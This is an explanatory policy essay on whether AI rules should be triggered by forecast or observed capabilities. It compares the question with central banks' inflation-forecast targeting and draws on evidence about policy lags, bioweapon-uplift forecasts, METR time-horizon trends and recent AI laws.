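# Should AI regulation act on forecast or observed capabilities?

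## Two kinds of trigger for AI rules

A rule about artificial intelligence (AI) needs a trigger, a condition that brings it into force. For example, a law may require a developer to protect a model from theft, or to block certain requests, once the model has a dangerous capability. A capability is something an AI system can do when someone uses it well. The rule can start when tests or actual use have shown the capability (an observed trigger), or when there is good reason to expect it by some date (a forecast trigger). Lawmakers, AI companies and economists disagree about which to rely on.

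Biological weapons are a useful example because AI companies have published forecasts about their models' ability to help people make them. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its high-risk threshold "in the near future". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes both companies.

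Under a law with a forecast trigger and a twelve-month horizon, a regulator who read those passages that spring would have acted in April, ordering the developers to build filters against weapons questions, test them and secure the model files before the next release. If the next models had then fallen short of the forecast, the order would have been a false alarm. Developers would have spent money and turned away some legitimate biologists to stop a capability that did not arrive in time to matter. Under an observed trigger, the same regulator would have spent April preparing tests and issued the order only once they showed that a finished model gave novices real help. The danger is a late response, in which the regulator acts only after the capability has begun to do harm.

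The companies' decisions fit neither kind of trigger very well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards switched on. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decision at OpenAI, which activated its safeguards for two later models as a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Both companies acted because their tests no longer reassured them that the capability was absent. A regulator could write this kind of trigger into law too. The developer would then have to show that the capability was absent, whereas an ordinary observed trigger requires someone else to show that it is present.

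### Inputs, capability, deployment and harm

In this debate the word "evidence" covers at least four things, and a regulator can forecast or observe any of them. For the biological case they look like this:

| | What a regulator could observe | What a regulator could forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computation that a developer used to train a model | Computation that developers will use next year |
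| Capability | Test scores; results of trials with novices | The date by which a model will give novices real help |
| Deployment | Who uses the model, and behind which safeguards | How widely the next model will spread |
| Harm | An attack, or an attempt at one | The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic |

Inputs are the easiest to count. A compute threshold is a legal line set at an amount of computation used to train a model, a figure the developer already has. The trigger is observed, but it relies on a forecast about capability, because legislators choose the number expecting models above it to be dangerous. That forecast can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve their models by letting them use more computation while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

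Researchers observe a model's capabilities by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that let researchers compare models' scores. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. An uplift study compares how well people do with the model against how well others do with, for instance, only the internet. Researchers also measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

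These methods can give quite different impressions of the same model. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but that score does not show whether o3 would help a beginner do better in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to measure how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. While the trial was under way, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted its results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also recorded in advance how each possible result would change their view of the risk. This second step was necessary because the trial measured capability, and estimating the danger from that capability requires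 further judgment.

Some of those judgments concern deployment. A model behind a company's filters may score the same on every test as a model with open weights, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The company can still change its filters after release, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Experts have forecast harms as well as capabilities. In a survey reported in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots), experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to meet these benchmarks in 2030 at the earliest, but further research found that it had already met some of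 them.

The experts in the survey were wrong by years about when the capability would arrive. Its early arrival neither refutes nor confirms their other forecast, that the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if the capability did arrive. Nobody will be able to check that figure against events for a long time. The experts also thought that countermeasures, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would bring the risk back close to where it started. So even someone who accepts every number in the survey can favor a rule about laboratories' suppliers over a rule about models.

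Much of the disagreement over triggers comes from confusing these layers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill because there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the catastrophic kind from advanced models. Their objection concerns observed harm. A supporter of the bill who answers with a test score is talking about observed capability, and one who answers with a trend line is talking about forecast capability, so all of them can be correct.

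### The evidence dilemma

The underlying problem is commonly called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In the 2026 edition, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio and colleagues explain that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt and entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

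The earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that early measures can be harmful in themselves. This affects the choice of trigger, because a regulator can tolerate many false alarms if early rules waste effort at worst, but must justify each one if they do damage.

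The causes that Bengio and colleagues give for the dilemma include gaps in scientific understanding and developers knowing things about their models that outsiders do not. One scientific gap, which they call the evaluation gap, is that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The dilemma is made worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. The report takes no side on policy, and it does not specify whether the missing evidence is evidence of capability or of harm. Capabilities can be tested before release, but evidence of harm tends to come much later, so how long a government that promises to "wait for the evidence" will wait depends on which kind it means.

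### The comparison with central banks

Central banks have faced a version of this choice for decades. A central bank steers the economy mainly through its policy interest rate, which governs what commercial banks pay or earn on very short-term money. When it raises the rate, loans cost more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Many central banks have an inflation target, an announced rate of price increase that is most often about 2% a year. The policy lag, the time between a development and the effect of the response to it, makes the target hard to meet because a rate change takes a year or more to have most of its effect. Suppose inflation is 2% today and the bank's economists expect 4% in two years. A bank that looked only at current figures would do nothing until inflation had begun to rise, and its response would take effect later still. Many banks therefore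 set the rate so that forecast inflation, not current inflation, meets the target, a practice called inflation-forecast targeting.

AI regulators also face a lag, so central banking is a useful comparison for thinking about triggers, though it proves nothing about AI. Statistical offices publish inflation every month on an agreed index, economists can check decades of forecasts against what happened, and a central bank that has moved too far can reverse course at a later meeting. AI has no agreed unit of capability and a much shorter record of forecasts, and legislatures do not revise a law every few weeks.

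### Who would wait and who would act earlier

The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution makes the most thorough case for waiting. In a 2024 essay, whose conclusion appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argued that if the consequences of AI are complex and unforeseen, regulators cannot foresee them either, and that society's institutions should "detect and remedy problems as they occur". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers called for urgent preparation. Cochrane responded in July 2026 on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saying, "You have to wait and see." He thinks governments that steer a technology early mostly slow it down to protect somebody, and he blamed vague fears for a lost generation of nuclear power.

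Cochrane was talking mainly about jobs. Labor markets shed and create jobs continuously, and a government can watch the figures and respond as they change. On other dangers, such as cyberattacks, he cited early aviation, where people fixed problems as they went. That approach works for harms that come one at a time, as plane crashes do, but it is much less reassuring for an engineered epidemic, where the first observed harm could be enormous.

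Cochrane was just as skeptical about forecasts in his own field. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, had suggested before taking the post that an AI boom might hold prices down and allow lower interest rates. Cochrane told the Cato Institute's host that he saw no obvious need to get ahead of such a boom, even if one could forecast it. His point applies well beyond interest rates, because an accurate forecast is a reason to act early only if waiting would do some harm.

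In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called for proactive guardrails and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." In the terms used above, he objected that the bill regulated inputs and neglected capability and deployment. It selected models by their cost and the computation behind them, so it could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous, and it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His message is therefore hard to classify, although accounts of the debate often put him among those who would wait, and Casper and colleagues cite the veto as an argument against acting on risks that nobody has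 yet observed.

Newsom also faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. A trajectory extends into the future, so he was asking for better forecasts at least as much as for more observation. In a California State Senate press release, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it had no basis in empirical evidence and noted that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks as "real and rapidly increasing".

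Casper and colleagues argue that thin evidence, usually given as a reason to wait, is a reason to pass documentation and reporting rules for developers now, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. The economist Jason Abaluck goes further in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He proposes that AI evaluators inside the laboratories estimate the probability of specific disasters, and that these forecasts trigger regulation, because red-teaming and experience after release may reveal a dangerous capability too late. His proposal requires roughly accurate probabilities because binding restrictions would depend on them, whereas a duty to file documents does little damage if the worry behind it proves unfounded.

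Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, who both write on AI policy, are among those with views in between. They take AI's risks seriously but warn about writing rules too soon, which is one side of the evidence dilemma.

The California Report, which grew out of the veto, takes a different middle position. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the governor had turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for the trajectory analysis he wanted. In the report that followed in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue neither for nor against any particular bill, but they count modeling, simulation, historical comparison and theoretical prediction as evidence, alongside observed harm. For example, they say nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

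The example is a good argument against requiring observed harm, but a weaker one for forecast triggers, because it starts from a weapon that already exists and whose physics is well understood. A forecast that next year's model will be able to coach a novice through building a pathogen has no comparable theory behind it and rests on trends in test scores and the judgment of people close to the work. According to the same report, experts disagree on whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there is partial evidence for all three views.

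## How delay makes the case for acting on forecasts

Central banks set interest rates by forecasts that are often wrong, mainly because rate changes take time to affect inflation. Mervyn King, then chief economist of the Bank of England, argued in *The inflation target five years on* (1997) that raising rates only after inflation had begun to rise "would usually be too late to prevent a further rise in inflation". Waiting that long would also make both inflation and output less stable. An AI regulator can make the same argument, but its strength depends on how long AI rules take to work and how much AI changes in the meantime.

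### From a rate change to prices

In *About a rate of (general) interest*, an account of the Bank of England staff's view, Burr and Willems (2024) describe how a change in the policy rate reaches prices in two stages. Financial markets respond first, and fairly quickly, moving mortgage rates, share prices and the exchange rate. Households and businesses respond more slowly. A household with a fixed-rate mortgage pays nothing extra until the deal ends, although some start saving for it sooner. Once payments rise, borrowers cut their spending by about £50 for every extra £100 they owe. Businesses then sell less, but most do not lower their prices right away. Before the pandemic, only about a fifth of UK prices changed each month, and employers typically reset wages once a year.

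Most estimates of the total delay exceed a year. The Bank of England's *The transmission mechanism of monetary policy* (1999) used the bank's economic model and found the largest effect on output after about one year and on inflation after about two. Kahn and Parrish's *Conducting Monetary Policy With Inflation Targets* gave minimums of six months for output and 18 months for inflation. Batini and Nelson's *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* (2001) used British and American data from 1953 to 2001 and confirmed Milton Friedman's 1972 finding that monetary policy takes more than a year to have its peak effect on inflation.

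*Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havránek and Rusnák, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 198 estimates, from 67 studies of 30 countries, of how many months after an interest rate rise prices fall furthest below where they would otherwise have been. Havránek and Rusnák corrected for weaknesses in some of the studies' methods and found an average lag of 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19. The lag was about 15 months in the Czech Republic, 40 in the United Kingdom and 42 in the United States. They found that it was longer in countries with more developed financial systems, where banks have more ways to protect themselves against a surprise change in rates.

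In about half of the estimates behind the 29-month average, prices were still falling when the study's time frame ended, so Havránek and Rusnák counted the last month as the low point. In the other half, prices fell and then recovered, and the lag averaged only 18 months. Havránek and Rusnák also measured the price level, whereas central banks target inflation, the speed at which prices rise. A rate increase has its largest effect on inflation while prices are still falling further below their old path, some time before they reach the low. A lag of 29 months for prices is therefore compatible with a lag of two years or less for inflation.

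Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues found an even slower response in a larger meta-analysis, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation*. Across 409 studies, output was lowest two years after a rate rise and prices after four to five. They also concluded that researchers tend to publish results that fit the theory, which makes rate rises look more powerful than they are. A simple average of the studies suggested that a one-point rise lowers prices by 0.75% at most, but correcting for this bias reduced the figure to around 0.15%. Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models*, compared the same evidence with the models that European central banks use. In both, output was lowest after about two years and prices after about four. Burr and Willems, however, cite an estimate that UK prices respond most strongly after only one year.

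After decades of monthly data, economists still disagree about the length of the lag by a factor of about four, and about the strength of the effect by at least as much. But they can conclude that a central bank should look ahead, because that only requires the lag to be long compared with the time inflation takes to move.

### How inflation-forecast targeting works

The Bank of England used to describe its policy with the simple criterion that projected consumer price inflation should equal 2.0% eight quarters ahead (quoted in Michael Woodford, *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, 2007). In May 2007, for instance, the bank's rate-setting committee would have been looking at projected inflation for the spring of 2009.

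The committee first agrees on assumptions about things such as world trade, recent shocks to the economy and how strongly interest rates affect spending. It must also assume a path for its own interest rate over the next few years, such as the one financial markets expect. The bank uses these assumptions to produce a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if it follows that path. It publishes the forecast as a fan chart, in which bands of color show how likely each level of inflation is. The darkest band is the narrowest one with a 10% chance of containing the result, and the bands widen and fade further into the future.

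The committee then looks at the chart eight quarters ahead. If the darkest band passes above the 2% target, the assumed interest rates are too low and the committee considers a higher path, or a lower one if the band passes below. Once the band goes through the target, the committee sets today's rate according to that path. Three months later, it repeats the process with new data and moves the horizon forward by a quarter, so the bank always aims two years ahead but never has to keep the same forecast for two years.

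Woodford notes that the criterion simplifies what the bank did. King, speaking when the target was 2.5% on a different price index, said that the committee could not use the forecast mechanically. After a large shock, for example, it might be better to take more than two years to bring inflation back to target, because doing it faster would reduce output too much.

Andrew Haldane (1997), in *Some Issues in Inflation Targeting*, a Bank of England paper, writes the basic idea as a formula:

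i = γ × (expected inflation at the horizon − target)

Here i is the interest rate, measured from its normal level, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the bank responds. Haldane shows that γ has to be greater than 1 in a simple model of the economy. If the bank expects inflation to rise by one point and raises its rate by less than that, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing falls, people spend more, and prices rise even faster.

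### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Inflation is at the 2% target. The central bank's economists forecast that it will be 4% in two years if the interest rate doesn't change. Raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point two years later and has no effect before then.

The forecast is two points above the target, so the bank needs to raise its rate by 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. If it does this today and the forecast is correct, inflation will be 2% in two years. If it waits two years, until inflation has reached 4%, the increase will take two more years to work, and inflation will stay at 4% until then.

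Now suppose the forecast was wrong, and inflation would have stayed at the 2% target without any action. The bank that waited is still on target, while the bank that acted has pushed inflation down to 0%, and people have lost income and jobs because of its high interest rate.

| | Forecast correct | Forecast false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate by 4 points now | 2% in two years | 0% in two years |
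| Wait for inflation to rise | 4% from year two to year four | 2% throughout |

A bank can also go halfway and raise its rate by two points. Inflation is then 3% if the forecast is correct and 1% if it is false, so the bank misses its target by one point either way. King mentioned a related argument by the economist William Brainard, who showed in 1967 that a bank unsure how strongly its rate affects the economy may do better to move cautiously toward the rate it thinks it needs. King added that nobody knew whether this fully justified how cautious central banks actually are.

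The invented half-point effect is somewhat high. In the Bank of England's 1999 model, a one-point rise in interest rates that lasted a year lowered inflation by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If that effect scales up, lowering inflation by two points would take a rise of five to ten points. Acting on the forecast would then mean a much larger rise, which would do more damage to output if the forecast were wrong.

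Waiting can also create a new problem. Haldane compares the forward-looking formula with one that responds to current inflation, and finds that the second produces cycles. In the invented example, suppose the pressure on prices lasts, so that inflation always returns to 4% unless the rate is high. A bank that looks only at current inflation raises its rate by two points for each point that inflation is above target. In year two inflation is 4%, so the bank raises the rate by four points. In year four inflation is back at the 2% target, so the bank removes the whole increase. By year six inflation is at 4% again, and the cycle repeats. If the bank responds more strongly, with three points for each point of inflation, the swings grow, and inflation goes from 4% to 1%, then to 5.5%, then to below zero.

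### How long an AI rule takes

An AI rule also works with a lag. Someone has to recognize that a capability is dangerous, lawmakers have to pass a rule, companies need time to comply, and their measures take time to work.

Recognizing a capability can take months even when researchers know what to look for. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones before the results came out.

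The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example of a long lag in lawmaking and compliance. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not covered. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for one group of systems, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, and on August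 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

It would be unfair to treat this slow case as typical. The Act covers most of the economy in 27 countries, and its high-risk duties mostly depend on what a system is used for, not on the capabilities of the newest models. American states have been faster. California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits do not start until 2028, about 18 months after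 the signing and longer still after lawmakers began writing the bill.

An audit that starts in 2028 has its effect later, because the auditor needs time to examine the developer and the developer needs time to fix what the auditor finds.

Central banks and AI regulators face delay at different stages. A central bank can recognize a problem and change the rate within weeks, but then waits a year or more for the economy to respond. With AI, most of the known delay comes before a rule applies. Once it applies, some measures can work almost immediately, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The difference matters because a legislature chooses its own timetable, whereas a central bank can do little about how often employers reset wages.

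### What can change during the wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then tested AI models on the same tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer or person can check.

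If a policy lag lasts L months and horizons double every D months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the lag. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month lag like the one before the Illinois audits contains five doublings, a 32-fold increase. If a model had a horizon of 27 hours when the law passed, its successors would have a horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, when the audits began.

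The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR earlier estimated it at seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a previous update. At that pace, horizons would double about 2.6 times in 18 months, growing about sixfold. The same 27 hours would become 160 hours, or four weeks of work.

| Duty | Became law | Applies from | Wait | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
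|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Illinois, audits | July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| EU, first high-risk duties | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | 2,200 times | 50 times |

The last row is a reason to doubt the method. A horizon of 27 hours multiplied by 2,200 is almost thirty years of full-time work, and nobody has good evidence that the trend will continue that far. The two doubling times give nearly the same forecast over three months, but over 40 months their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 40. A longer lag therefore makes a forecast more necessary but much less reliable.

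The growth rate of time horizons has changed before. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons had begun to grow tenfold a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a large share of developers' spending on computation. The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though it could still come before the first Illinois audit.

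Some of the uncertainty about time horizons makes little difference to the calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction would give 23-fold to 47-fold growth over 18 months. That range is wide, but a regulator would probably make the same decision at either end of it.

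A more serious problem is that a 32-fold increase in task length may not mean a 32-fold increase in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with task length. Today's models are already well past 30 minutes, so the finding gives more reason to doubt comparisons with the early years of the trend than to dismiss the next few doublings.

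The trend also describes progress specifically on tasks whose results can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A regulator has more reason to rely on the trend for automated hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack succeeded, than for planning a complicated crime that depends on guesswork about people.

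Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) goes further, arguing that the trend is misleading about real work in general. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the lag calculation, which depends only on growth, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If dangerous tasks resemble this everyday work, waiting 18 months is less risky than the factor of 32 suggests. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence, and everyday office work may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

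The calculation also affects observed triggers, because a regulator can allow for the lag by setting the trigger low. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours and that a rule takes 18 months to work. If horizons double every seven months, the regulator should start when it observes a horizon of 27 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it should start at 5 hours. Both are observed triggers, since the regulator acts on a test result. But choosing between them requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

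### Where the comparison fails

Central banks can reasonably act on uncertain forecasts partly because they can act a little at a time. A bank might raise its rate by half a point, look at the next few months of data and stop if the pressure on prices had faded. It can also reverse the rise within weeks, before most of the effect on prices has arrived. In the worked example, acting on a false forecast drives inflation to 0%, but that assumes the bank raises its rate by four points and leaves it there for two years, which no real bank would do.

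A statute is much harder to adjust than an interest rate. Even the EU's amendment, best known for moving some dates, took eight months from proposal to law. A legislature that acts on a false forecast may leave companies with a useless duty for years, and by then consultants, officials and large developers may have an interest in keeping it. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before passing a law than before changing a rate.

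The harm from a late response can be even harder to undo with AI. If the bank in the example waits too long, people live with 4% inflation for two extra years, but the bank can still bring it down. Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded, so if an open-weight model turns out to have a dangerous capability, a regulator can restrict the next model but not that one. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for inflation. It is weaker for a model that runs only on a company's own servers, because the company can still withdraw it.

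Interest rates and AI rules also work differently. A higher interest rate lowers inflation, which is what the bank has forecast. Most AI rules try to limit the harm from a capability without reducing the capability itself, for instance by requiring a developer to guard the model or check who is using it. Haldane's cycles therefore do not carry over directly, because these measures do not make the next model less capable. Lawmakers also have little evidence about how much a given AI rule reduces risk, whereas economists have hundreds of studies on the effect of interest rates, even though their estimates vary a great deal.

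Expectations can shorten the lag in both monetary policy and AI regulation, though less dependably for AI. Burr and Willems report that the Bank of England raised its rate by just under one percentage point between December 2021 and June 2022, while longer-term interest rates rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because investors expected more increases. Borrowing therefore became more expensive before the bank had made those further increases. AI companies may likewise prepare for a rule before it applies, but they could also hurry to release a model before the deadline, or do nothing because they expect lawmakers to postpone it. Companies that spent money preparing for the EU's August 2026 deadline have learned that waiting would have been cheaper.

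### Shortening the delay

Someone who prefers observed triggers can reply that the lag is too long because governments have organized themselves badly, and that they should fix this before regulating on forecasts. Parliament does not vote on interest rates, for example. In 1997 the British government kept the power to set the inflation target and gave a committee at the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, which King described as a division between the goal and the instrument. Lawmakers could do something similar for AI by deciding which dangers to prevent and giving a standing agency the power to issue, change and withdraw orders.

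Agencies with emergency powers can act within days. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, without needing a new law. The AI Act already gives the European Commission a similar power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If an agency could cut the lag from 18 months to three, horizons would grow by a factor of less than two during the wait, even at METR's fastest pace. Waiting for observed capabilities would then lose little compared with acting on a forecast.

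The 737 MAX also shows that a fast response can come too late. The aviation agency acted quickly after the second crash, but another plane of the same model had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and 346 people had died in the two accidents. An agency that can act within days still has to recognize when it should. Lawmakers also have to create an AI agency, hire people who understand AI models and give it legal powers before an emergency, so even people who want to wait for evidence of a dangerous capability have to act early on this.

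A flexible agency would also make it less risky to act on forecasts, because an official who can withdraw an order next month does not need to be as sure as a legislator whose law may last for a decade. Delegation therefore weakens both the argument that regulators must rely on forecasts and one of the main arguments against letting them do so.

However quickly an agency gives an order, a safeguard takes time to build. A developer may be able to switch on an existing filter the same day, so an observed trigger could work well for that kind of safeguard. But protecting model weights from a skilled foreign intelligence service requires new hardware, new buildings and new working habits. If that takes a year, horizons will have grown tenfold by the time the developer finishes, at the current pace measured by METR.

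## What central banks learned from forecast errors and from waiting

Central banks have to look ahead because their policies take a long time to affect the economy, but their forecasts can still be wrong. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has made mistakes both by relying on forecasts and by waiting. In the 1970s it acted on forecasts based on a badly mistaken view of the economy. In 2020 it promised to wait for observed results before raising interest rates, and inflation then rose to its highest level in four decades. Neither episode is a clean experiment, but together they are probably the best evidence available on how forecast-based and observation-based triggers fail.

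### The 1970s: a wrong estimate of the present

To forecast inflation, a central bank needs to know how much spare capacity the economy has today. Economists compare actual output with potential output, which is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The difference is the output gap. When output is far below potential, firms have idle machines and many people are looking for work, so the bank can expect inflation to fall and can keep interest rates low. But economists can't observe potential output, so they have to estimate it, partly from the trend in productivity.

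Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and the Fed took years to recognize this. The economist Athanasios Orphanides compared the output gaps the Fed estimated at the time with those its staff calculated in 1994. According to Woodford, who reproduces the comparison, the Fed of the 1970s believed output was below potential for the whole decade, and by as much as 15% in early 1975. By 1994 its staff thought output had been above potential throughout the decade except during the slump of 1974 to 1976, when the shortfall never exceeded 5%.

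A well-known formula that John Taylor published in 1993 lowers the interest rate by half a point for each percentage point that output is below potential. A central bank that applied it to the Fed's figures in early 1975, which overstated the shortfall by ten points or more, would have set its rate at least five points too low.

The Fed did not have Taylor's formula, but it acted much as if it did. In *Monetary Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, Orphanides (2002) evaluated the Fed's decisions using the forecasts policymakers had at the time. He found that policy was "essentially indistinguishable" from the systematic, forward-looking approach that economists often recommend, although the numbers behind it were bad.

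Orphanides and Williams describe the same problem with estimates of unemployment in *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy*. Policymakers in the 1960s thought unemployment could fall to about 4% before inflation rose, and by 1970 they had probably raised that estimate to around 4.5%. Both figures were too low. After the recession that began in late 1969, unemployment was well above them, so the Fed stimulated the economy and expected inflation to fall anyway. The expansion of 1971 to 1973 pushed demand far beyond what the economy could supply. The Fed made a similar mistake after the recession of 1975.

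Orphanides and Williams calculated that the correlation between these errors from one quarter to the next was 0.98, so a central bank that was wrong in one quarter would be wrong in almost exactly the same way three months later. In their model of the US economy, the Fed could have avoided the high inflation and high unemployment of the 1970s, even with the oil shocks, by responding less strongly to its estimates of unemployment.

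That result comes from a simulation, and economists disagree about what went wrong. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler had argued that the Fed responded too weakly to inflation itself. Orphanides and Williams found that, according to the data available at the time, the Fed raised rates by more than one point for each point of inflation. This met the condition in Haldane's formula, but inflation still rose.

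Forecasts of AI capability have the same weakness, because they also start from an estimate of what today's models can do. If tests understate current capabilities, the forecast dates will be too late even if the trend line is right.

### The forecasts of 2021 to 2023

Central banks' forecasts were fairly accurate in the late 2010s and then failed at the same time. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks. It used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large misses more weight. If four forecasts miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 points, the average miss is 2 points but the root mean squared error is about 2.6.

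The table shows this error, in percentage points, for forecasts of inflation one year ahead.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
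| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters, on UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

In early 2021, a central bank judging its forecasts by its record from 2015 to 2019 would in most cases have expected errors of well under a percentage point. The errors that followed at the Bank of England and the ECB were more than seven times as large. Past accuracy was also a poor guide to which bank would forecast better, since the Riksbank had the best record of the six banks in the calm years and the worst in the turbulent ones.

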